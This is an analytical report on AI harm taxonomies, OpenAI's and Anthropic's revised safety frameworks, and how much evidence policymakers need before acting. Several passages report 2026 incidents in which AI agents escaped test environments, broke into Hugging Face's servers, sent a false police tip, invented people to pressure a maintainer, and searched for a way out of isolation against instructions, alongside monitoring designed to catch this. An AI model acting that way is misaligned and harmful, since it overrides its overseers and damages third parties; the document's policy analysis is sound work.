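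Recoding can't recover cases that nobody submitted in 2025. Once the category exists, people may also start looking for examples to submit, which would raise the count even if agents behaved no differently. Readers can at least use the version labels to tell when to suspect this. Version labels would also help with the MIT labels in the AIID, some of which seem to have changed between two copies of the database.

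### Building categories from Reddit

Rowe and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, built their taxonomy of Reddit posts partly to make revision faster. A language model extracted about 1.6 million short concepts, such as "API token leaks", from the posts about harm. It merged them in batches of 200 until about 43,000 remained. The researchers ranked these by how many posts mentioned them and gave the top 20,000 to the model, which arranged them into categories and subcategories. The model then labelled every post.

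The researchers compared the result with the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. Their taxonomy fully covered 13, partly covered eight and missed three, including AI welfare and the centralisation of power. Some posts did discuss the missing subjects, but too few for a category. The taxonomy also contained harms that MIT's did not list separately:

- unfair pay algorithms for gig workers
- companies training models on people's data without proper consent
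- extra work when employers adopt AI too early
- grief when a company discontinues an AI companion

Two researchers checked the labels on 60 posts, which had 129 labels in total. They agreed on about 72% of the posts before discussing their differences, and then judged 89% of the labels correct. The disagreement matters because a trend in a small subdivision could depend on how the model interprets ambiguous posts. But the model applied one finished taxonomy to all 18 months of posts, so the trends don't contain false jumps caused by adding a category halfway through.

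A system that ranks concepts by popularity can miss new harms, because a new harm may begin with a handful of posts. A harm described by only 12 people might never reach the top 20,000 concepts. Grief over companions got its own subdivision more than three years after Replika's change, because many people had written about it by then. The researchers could have found it earlier with older data, but only once enough people had lost a companion and posted about it.

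### Learning from 9,705 news articles

A framework can also list ways to respond to harm. MIT's AI Risk Mitigation Taxonomy combines 831 measures from 13 published frameworks. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied what people did after incidents. They used the language model GPT-5-mini to extract responses from 9,705 news articles in the AIID, the AIAAIC repository and the OECD's monitor. About 6,900 articles mentioned a response. The model drafted categories from batches of 2,000 incidents, and the researchers compared them with MIT's taxonomy by hand.

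They added two subcategories to MIT's existing categories, for investigating incidents and for training and supporting people. They also created four new categories, with seven subcategories between them:

- corrective and restrictive actions, such as withdrawing a feature
- legal, regulatory and enforcement actions, such as lawsuits and fines
- financial, economic and market controls, such as compensation
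- avoidance and denial, in which a company rejects responsibility or denies that its AI caused harm

GPT-5-mini assigned 23,994 labels, of which 9,629 were for the new subcategories and 14,365 for the old ones. Popchanovska and colleagues describe this as a 67% increase in coverage, which is the number of new labels divided by the number of old ones. The new subcategories account for 40% of all labels, which is good evidence that the published frameworks had left out much of what happens after an incident. Neither percentage measures how accurate the labels are. The researchers checked 300 texts by hand and revised their instructions until they were satisfied, counting a label as correct if they agreed on it among themselves.

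The study's title refers to what works, but its labels record only what somebody did. Popchanovska and colleagues acknowledge that denial serves to limit a company's liability rather than reduce the harm, yet their taxonomy still counts it as mitigation. News articles also favour visible responses, such as lawsuits, and may not cover a fault that an engineer quietly fixes.

### When a category is too broad to act on

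The largest category in the Reddit study is "User Frustration and Dissatisfaction", which applies to 45% of posts. Rowe and colleagues expected this, because people who describe other harms are usually frustrated too, and they suggest that policymakers give it lower priority. A regulator could not decide how to respond from the 45% figure alone.

Privacy is a more serious example. The study found 74,000 posts about it and divided them among leaks of personal information, leaks of business secrets, training on data without consent, and surveillance. Stopping a chatbot from showing one customer's passwords to another does not help a user whose privacy settings change back after every update. A broad taxonomy would put both problems under "privacy", so a fall in one could hide a rise in the other.

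Making every category narrower gives annotators more borderline cases to disagree about. It also leaves fewer incidents in each category, which makes trends less reliable. The right level of detail depends on who has to act on the information. A minister deciding which regulator should get more money may only need the category "privacy", while an engineer fixing the problem needs to know which data leaked and how.

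### OpenAI's rules before and after the breach

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company handles AI capabilities that could cause severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) reduced the framework's risk levels to two. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and needs sufficient safeguards before release. A model with "Critical" capability could create new routes to severe harm, and needs safeguards during development as well.

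OpenAI applied these levels to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It moved persuasion out of the framework and into its product rules and misuse investigations. It put long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards in a separate group of risks for further research, because they did not yet meet its criteria for full tracking. Those two risks were probably the closest to what its agents did at Hugging Face 15 months later.

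After the breach, OpenAI changed its practices before it changed the framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the changes to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI had previously focused its monitoring on internal use of its best models and on its largest training runs. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations involving tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity.

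The two reasons can be partly separated. The rule for models like Sol covers the kind of system involved in the breach. OpenAI added a stricter rule, monitoring all use of Astra with tools, after it concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra had reached this level. That did not require a new framework, since the 2025 version already called for stronger safeguards.

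OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It mentions this as a burden of the new rules, not as a reason for any change. It also promised to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, the company said that its most advanced training environments would have no live internet access and that the breach had shown it could not rely on isolation alone.

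### Anthropic loosens one rule and tightens others

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the pledge in earlier versions to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Nathan Calvin, whose list of complaints appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the new version as abandoning unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.

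In August 2026, Anthropic tightened its safeguards, which it linked to its own incidents. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* describes software that detects a model trying to escape a test, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security work. According to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*, outside testers now have to run tests without internet access, monitor them continuously and confirm whether a task is possible. These rules for running tests did not restore the pledge to pause.

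In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a six-week delay in developing new models. Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d‘IA* reports that he said the decision was not linked to any incident. The company will review the delay in January and extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress.

| Change | Reason the company gave |
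|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: may adjust its requirements after a rival's release | Competition |
| OpenAI, April 2025: more automated testing | Models improve more often |
| OpenAI, August 2026: wider monitoring and stronger isolation | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's capabilities |
| OpenAI, September 2026: Critical safeguards for Astra | Astra's capabilities |
| Anthropic, February 2026: no pause without a significant lead | Competition, according to Semafor's report |
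| Anthropic, August 2026: stricter rules for tests | Its own incidents |
| Anthropic, November 2026: a six-week delay | Safety progress, not an incident |

In this small set of changes, companies attributed tighter rules to incidents and new capabilities, and looser ones to competition. They may also have had reasons they didn't give. For example, a company that has just broken into someone else's servers would benefit from announcing stricter rules, regardless of its other plans.

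### Rules that fit the last incident

Anthropic's new rules for testers closely match what had gone wrong. Models had reached the internet by mistake, so tests must now run without internet access. Some tasks had been impossible, so testers must check that tasks can be completed. These rules would probably have prevented the July incidents, but they would not have stopped Claude Haiku 4.5 from sending its false tip to the police, because that model was supposed to use live websites.

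OpenAI tested its new monitoring by replaying the records of the Hugging Face breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The result is encouraging, but the engineers built the system already knowing what the agents had done.

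An incident in September was a better test. A model in training reached the internet through a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates web addresses into network addresses. August's isolation rules had not closed this route. But the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. According to IT之家, OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

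The monitoring may have done better because it checks for a general pattern, such as unauthorised access, whatever route the model takes, but one incident isn't enough to establish this. Companies could learn more by testing new rules on incidents that weren't used to write them, including other companies' incidents. OpenAI could, for instance, replay the British test in which Mythos 5 invented people to pressure a software maintainer. That agent was already allowed to use the internet, so isolation would not have helped, and the monitoring would have had to detect the deception.

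### Thresholds that move as models approach them

A company sets a threshold when its models are well below it and complying requires no sacrifice. As the models get closer, complying can delay a valuable product, and the company can usually change the threshold on its own.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk, but after its April 2025 revision it would consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2023 framework rated models after taking safeguards into account. A powerful model with good safeguards could have counted as "medium" under the old rules and "High" under the new ones without being any more dangerous. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical comparison of the two texts, considers the new structure more sensible. But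 it objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work, so the framework isn't much of a commitment.

The provision about rivals is a clearer case of loosening. Fortune reported that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical" risk if another company had already released something similar. OpenAI's own announcement referred to a rival's "high-risk system" that lacked comparable safeguards. The company promised to confirm that the situation had changed, announce any adjustment, keep its own safeguards more protective, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

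A reasonable argument for such a provision is that one company can prevent less harm by holding back a dangerous capability that is already available elsewhere. But suppose two companies both apply it. One releases a model with weak safeguards, the other relaxes its rules to match, and the first then cites its rival when it relaxes the next rule. Each step adds only a little risk compared with the one before, but after several steps neither company has the safeguards it started with. OpenAI's check on overall risk could prevent this if it measured risk against the original rules, but OpenAI carries out the check itself.

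New evidence may also show that a threshold was too strict and should be relaxed. Outsiders can judge this only if they can see the old wording, the new wording and the evidence for the change. Anthropic publishes some of this information for its Frontier Safety Roadmap, the list of dated goals that accompanies its current policy. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) preserves the text of goals the company has completed or meaningfully changed. One goal from February 2026 was for Anthropic to become, by January 2027, at least as good at getting past its own safeguards against chemical and biological weapons as all participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic recorded the goal as completed on 6 October and removed it from the roadmap on 19 October, but the archive page still shows its original wording, deadline and date.

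## How much evidence is needed before acting on a risk?

OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their rules for testing agents in August 2026, after agents had already broken into strangers' computers. They could have acted earlier, on warnings and laboratory results, but they would have known less about which rules would help. David Collingridge described this dilemma, now named after him, in 1980. A technology is easier to change before its effects are clear, because later so many people and businesses depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. The maker of the chatbot Replika could have left out sexual conversations at the start without upsetting anyone, but many users grieved when it removed them in 2023.

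*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Collingridge worried that a technology becomes harder to change, and the evidence dilemma adds that it may also have advanced by the time researchers finish studying it.

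The report by Bengio and colleagues, for example, covered evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control. Five months after the report came out, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. People could still stop the agents, so the break-in doesn't refute the report's conclusion, but anyone deciding what to do about agents that August needed newer evidence.

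### When "if" turns into "then"

One objection to acting early is that people start to treat a possibility as a fact. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, made this objection to ethicists debating immortality and mind-reading machines. He described a sentence that begins with a possible technology and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. For example, if people could conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. That is a legitimate question about a hypothetical future, but people easily drop the "if" and claim that anyone who doubts such research today is complicit in murder.

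Nordmann also argued that ethical concern is scarce, so people who focus on incredible futures neglect technologies that are already changing lives. Other ethicists replied that an unlikely outcome can deserve attention if it would be bad enough, and that scientists would get no guidance if ethicists always waited until a technology was finished.

In a footnote, Nordmann exempted from his criticism the warning that the Netherlands will be submerged if global warming continues. It leads people to ask whether the trend will continue and whether they can stop it, and they can investigate both questions now. By this standard, a laboratory test of whether existing AI models resist replacement is legitimate, because it examines whether the "if" in a warning about AI already holds. The same standard rules out a story about a future superintelligence if no present observation could support or undermine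 the story.

In one of his examples, Nordmann criticised the argument that if machines come to act more independently, criminal law must hold them responsible. The condition is now partly met, because AI agents carry out long tasks with little supervision. But the conclusion still doesn't follow, since a court can hold a company responsible for its agent without treating the agent as a criminal.

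### The 2023 dispute over present and future harms

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. Three days later, DAIR (2023), a research institute founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, replied that the letter ignored harms AI was already causing, such as worker exploitation, data theft and the spread of synthetic media. DAIR also objected that talk of "powerful digital minds" makes the software seem responsible for what its builders do. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, likewise urged people to focus on "problems of today" after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton spoke publicly about his fears.

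In June 2023, an editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, answered that people can worry about two things at once. They also argued that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Both men have directed Cambridge research centres that study such risks, so they had a stake in the subject. But they claimed only that *Nature*'s editors lacked the expertise to rule out a catastrophe, not that one was likely.

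Whether concern about future AI risks distracts from current harms is partly an empirical question. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) disputes one version of the claim, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which distracts from current harms. It offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then caused more worry about extinction. Even if talk of extinction did increase investment, it would not follow that anyone neglected current harms as a result.

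*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hoes and Gilardi found that people who read about existential risks became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms. This is good evidence against a simple trade-off between the two concerns in individual readers' minds. It can't settle what happens in institutions, where funders have limited money and legislatures have limited time for AI.

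The two kinds of harm are also connected. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that present harms can make existential risks worse. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argue that dealing with current problems could help prevent extinction. Price and Connelly give the example of algorithms that keep people hooked on their devices. If these worsen a mental health crisis, society will find it harder to deal with every other threat. Some measures therefore appeal to both camps. DAIR supported the open letter's call for ways to trace synthetic media to its source, such as watermarks.

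### Evidence-based policy and its critics

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed at catastrophic risks from AI, and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". The same year Rishi Bommasani, an AI researcher at Stanford, and 16 co-authors argued in an essay that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before policymakers make heavy commitments in response.

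Supporters of this approach have a good argument that evidence on "marginal risk", the danger a technology adds to what already existed, helps show where rules should apply. Suppose a chatbot tells someone how to obtain a dangerous pathogen, but a search engine would have told them nearly as much. The chatbot's marginal risk is then small, and restricting it would prevent little. Stricter checks by companies that sell biological materials would guard against misuse of information from either source. Without evidence on marginal risk, a legislature could easily regulate the chatbot and leave the sellers alone.

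Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that too high a standard of evidence can prevent people from collecting the evidence needed to meet it. They distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive rules limit what developers can do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process rules limit how developers work, like a requirement to print nutrition facts on food. They argue that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but is a reason to adopt a process rule that would produce information.

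They list 15 such measures, including registration of the largest models, outside risk assessments, protection for whistleblowers and incident reporting. When they compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, only the EU had enacted an incident-reporting requirement. California has since enacted one too.

They also argue that the available evidence is biased. Developers can fairly easily notice and train away a model's openly hostile statements about a group, but the subtler associations that remain are much harder to measure. A government that acts only on existing evidence will therefore neglect harms that are difficult to study. Industries can also exploit demands for certainty. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

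A sincere request for evidence can sound like a stalling tactic. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the person making it also supports measures that would produce the evidence. Many supporters of evidence-based policy now do. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require disclosure, monitor effects afterwards and protect independent researchers from lawsuits. They also suggest agreeing in advance which findings will trigger which responses, so that people who expect different findings can still agree on a plan. On these points, they disagree less with people who favor acting earlier than the two sides' slogans suggest.

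However, Casper and colleagues may underestimate the cost of gathering evidence. They call the burden of registering a model "practically negligible" compared with the risks, which is plausible because registration is mostly paperwork. But some other methods, such as OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, are expensive.

### When acting is worth the cost

How sure people need to be before acting on a risk depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Price and Connelly borrow two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with mild chest pain, because sending home someone with a serious heart problem could be fatal. Criminal courts acquit some guilty people to avoid convicting innocent ones.

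A simple rule makes this explicit. Act when

probability × loss × share prevented > cost

Suppose a government is considering requiring companies to monitor AI agents that help run the electricity grid. It estimates a 2% chance each year that an agent will cause a major blackout, which would do $500 million of damage. Monitoring would prevent 40% of such blackouts and cost $3 million a year. The expected benefit is 0.02 × $500 million × 0.4, or $4 million a year, so the government should adopt the rule. If the probability were 1%, the benefit would be only $2 million, which is less than the cost. The benefit exceeds the cost only if the probability is above 1.5%.

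Evidence is rarely good enough to tell a 1% risk from a 2% risk, and experts' estimates can differ by far more than that. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, NASA's managers told the commission investigating the disaster that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, found that NASA's engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Challenger had already flown successfully nine times, as Casper and colleagues note. But even at the engineers' estimate, the chance of nine successes in a row was about 91%, so those flights were almost no help in judging which estimate was right.

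### What waiting is worth

The government could also wait and learn more. Suppose it thinks the yearly chance of a blackout is equally likely to be 0.5% or 3.5%, which still averages 2%. A one-year study costing $0.5 million would reveal which figure is right. Monitoring would bring a net benefit of $4 million a year if the chance is 3.5%, but a net loss of $2 million a year if it is 0.5%. The table shows the expected net benefit of each plan over ten years, ignoring inflation and interest.

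| Plan | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Adopt the rule for ten years, with no study | $10 million |
| Wait a year without learning anything, then adopt it | $9 million |
| Wait for the study, then adopt the rule only if the risk is high | $17.5 million |
| Adopt it now, run the study, and repeal the rule if the risk is low | $18.5 million |

A government that can easily repeal a rule should adopt it now and study the risk at the same time, but if it could never repeal the rule, it should study the risk first. Much of the argument about acting early is therefore about whether governments actually repeal rules that turn out to be unnecessary.

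Waiting is useful only if it produces evidence. To illustrate Casper and colleagues' argument with numbers, suppose the government can learn the true probability only from a year of monitoring. It might then be right to adopt a rule that fails the simple test. If the probability could be either 0.5% or 2%, the average would be 1.25%, too low to justify monitoring on its own. The first year would lose $0.5 million on average. But the government could then keep the rule if the risk was 2% and drop it otherwise, for an expected gain of $4 million over the full ten years.

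The government can tighten its rules after a blackout ends, but it gets no second attempt after a permanent loss. Suppose an accident would instead cause permanent damage worth $500 billion, and monitoring would still prevent 40% of such accidents at the same cost. Monitoring would then be worthwhile if the yearly probability of an accident were above about one in 67,000. This agrees with Price and Connelly's principle about disastrous failures.

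It also shows why their principle makes sceptics uneasy. No record of past events could distinguish a risk of one in 67,000 from one ten times smaller, and Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who say there are no past data for calibrating estimates of the risk from human-level AI. Anyone who names a large enough loss could therefore justify almost any measure, which is much like Nordmann's complaint. One answer is that nobody knows how much a measure would reduce such a poorly understood danger, so the share of the risk it prevents may be tiny too. The measure could also cause a permanent loss, for instance by delaying a medical treatment until some patients have died.

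Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price and Connelly suggest this rate as a very crude upper limit for a risk to humanity from AI. The comparison is hard to apply because they don't specify what in AI would correspond to one flight. It could be the release of a new model, a year of use or a single conversation, and these would give very different limits.

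### Who bears the harm

The formula adds up gains and losses regardless of who gains or loses. In the grid example, the electricity companies pay for the monitoring, while the person most at risk in a blackout may be someone at home on a ventilator. If the government measures losses in property and wages, a blackout in a rich district will count for more than one in a poor district, even if more people are hurt in the poor one. Many people would support the rule even if it cost somewhat more than the expected damage, because the people it protects can't protect themselves.

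Some harms also have no sensible price. A hiring system that rejects people because of their ethnicity violates their rights, even if they all find better jobs the next day. The formula can still help compare ways of preventing this, but it should not be used to decide whether the violation is acceptable.

### Who can make a harm count as real?

Someone has to supply the evidence, and some people find it easier than others to get a harm accepted as real. AI companies have the most evidence because they hold the logs and can test their systems, but they can also withhold it. In February 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong.

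A company may even avoid keeping internal records of risks. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns companies that an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible design fault could later help someone suing the company. Casper and colleagues therefore propose making documentation compulsory and letting courts compare a company's safety records with those of its competitors.

Most public databases depend on journalists, who can publish without the logs but tend to cover striking cases. Clinicians can examine patients and take their histories, as doctors did when treating people with chatbot-related delusions, but they see only people who seek or receive treatment.

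Courts can order companies to hand over documents, which makes their findings unusually persuasive, but few cases get that far. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds that difficulty in obtaining evidence often decides whether a claim can proceed, and that many cases end before trial. A lack of judgments against AI companies is therefore weak evidence that their products are safe. Civil courts also usually ask whether a defendant's conduct more likely than not caused a particular injury. That standard is reasonable for awarding damages, but a government that applied it to preventing blackouts would ignore any risk below 50%.

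People affected by a harm often notice it before anyone else does, but are consulted late. DAIR wanted migrants facing automated border controls, artists whose work had been used by companies, and workers traumatised by filtering AI outputs to have a say in regulation. These people know of consequences that a laboratory test would miss. But someone who has lost a job opportunity may not know whether an algorithm was responsible. Affected people's accounts can justify an investigation, but finding the cause may require records that only the company has.

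### Two readings of the summer of 2026

People drew different conclusions from the same evidence about the agent incidents of 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) treated the incidents as documented warning signs of loss of control. IST reported that the UK's AI Security Institute considered its own case the first in which risks from autonomy and deception had clearly appeared in a real-world setting without specific prompting. Tim Hua, who criticised Anthropic's account on LessWrong, also thought that a faulty test did not fully explain the models' behaviour.

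Anthropic initially took the milder view that its incidents were mainly an operational failure. IST complained that analyses of the summer's incidents had been either "very alarmist" or too dismissive, but did not name any of these analyses.

The milder reading explains a lot, since the tests had obvious flaws and IST itself found that the agents were trying to complete their tasks rather than pursue a broader goal. But two details in IST's account are hard to explain by bad test design alone. Earlier OpenAI models had met the same obstacle and given up. Another OpenAI model spent about an hour looking for a way out of its restricted environment to post its results publicly on GitHub, despite explicit instructions to post them only to Slack.

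By September, Anthropic had largely abandoned its first, milder account after replaying the incidents under different conditions. The replays were stronger evidence against that account than another similar incident would have been, because they tested how the models behaved when researchers changed the facts.

The more worried reading can also overstate the evidence. IST lists scheming among the behaviours in the three cases, but doesn't identify it in any of them when discussing them individually. Critics of research on AI scheming had warned a year earlier against using such terms loosely.

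The choice between the two readings matters less for measures with small downsides than for those with large ones. Isolating tests from the internet and monitoring them continuously makes sense under either reading. These measures should prevent most repeats if bad test design was the main problem, but they may not be enough if the models' own behaviour was also to blame, because some agents need internet access to do their jobs. A long pause in AI development has far larger downsides, so justifying it requires a higher estimate of either the probability of harm or its size, and the incidents don't provide a precise figure for either.

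Some people doubt that anything short of a disaster will lead to action. *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* (Cuthbertson, 2025) reports that Mario Herger, a technology trends researcher, predicted in 2021 that AI safety would get priority only after attackers killed thousands of people or stole hundreds of billions of euros. Sean McGregor, who started the AI Incident Database, hoped that a record of smaller incidents would be enough, just as oil spills and polluted rivers had led people to protect the environment.

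The summer's incidents killed nobody, but by early August campaigners had asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation, a House subcommittee had requested a briefing from OpenAI, and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. These responses count against the strongest version of Herger's prediction, although none required a company to change how it tested its agents.
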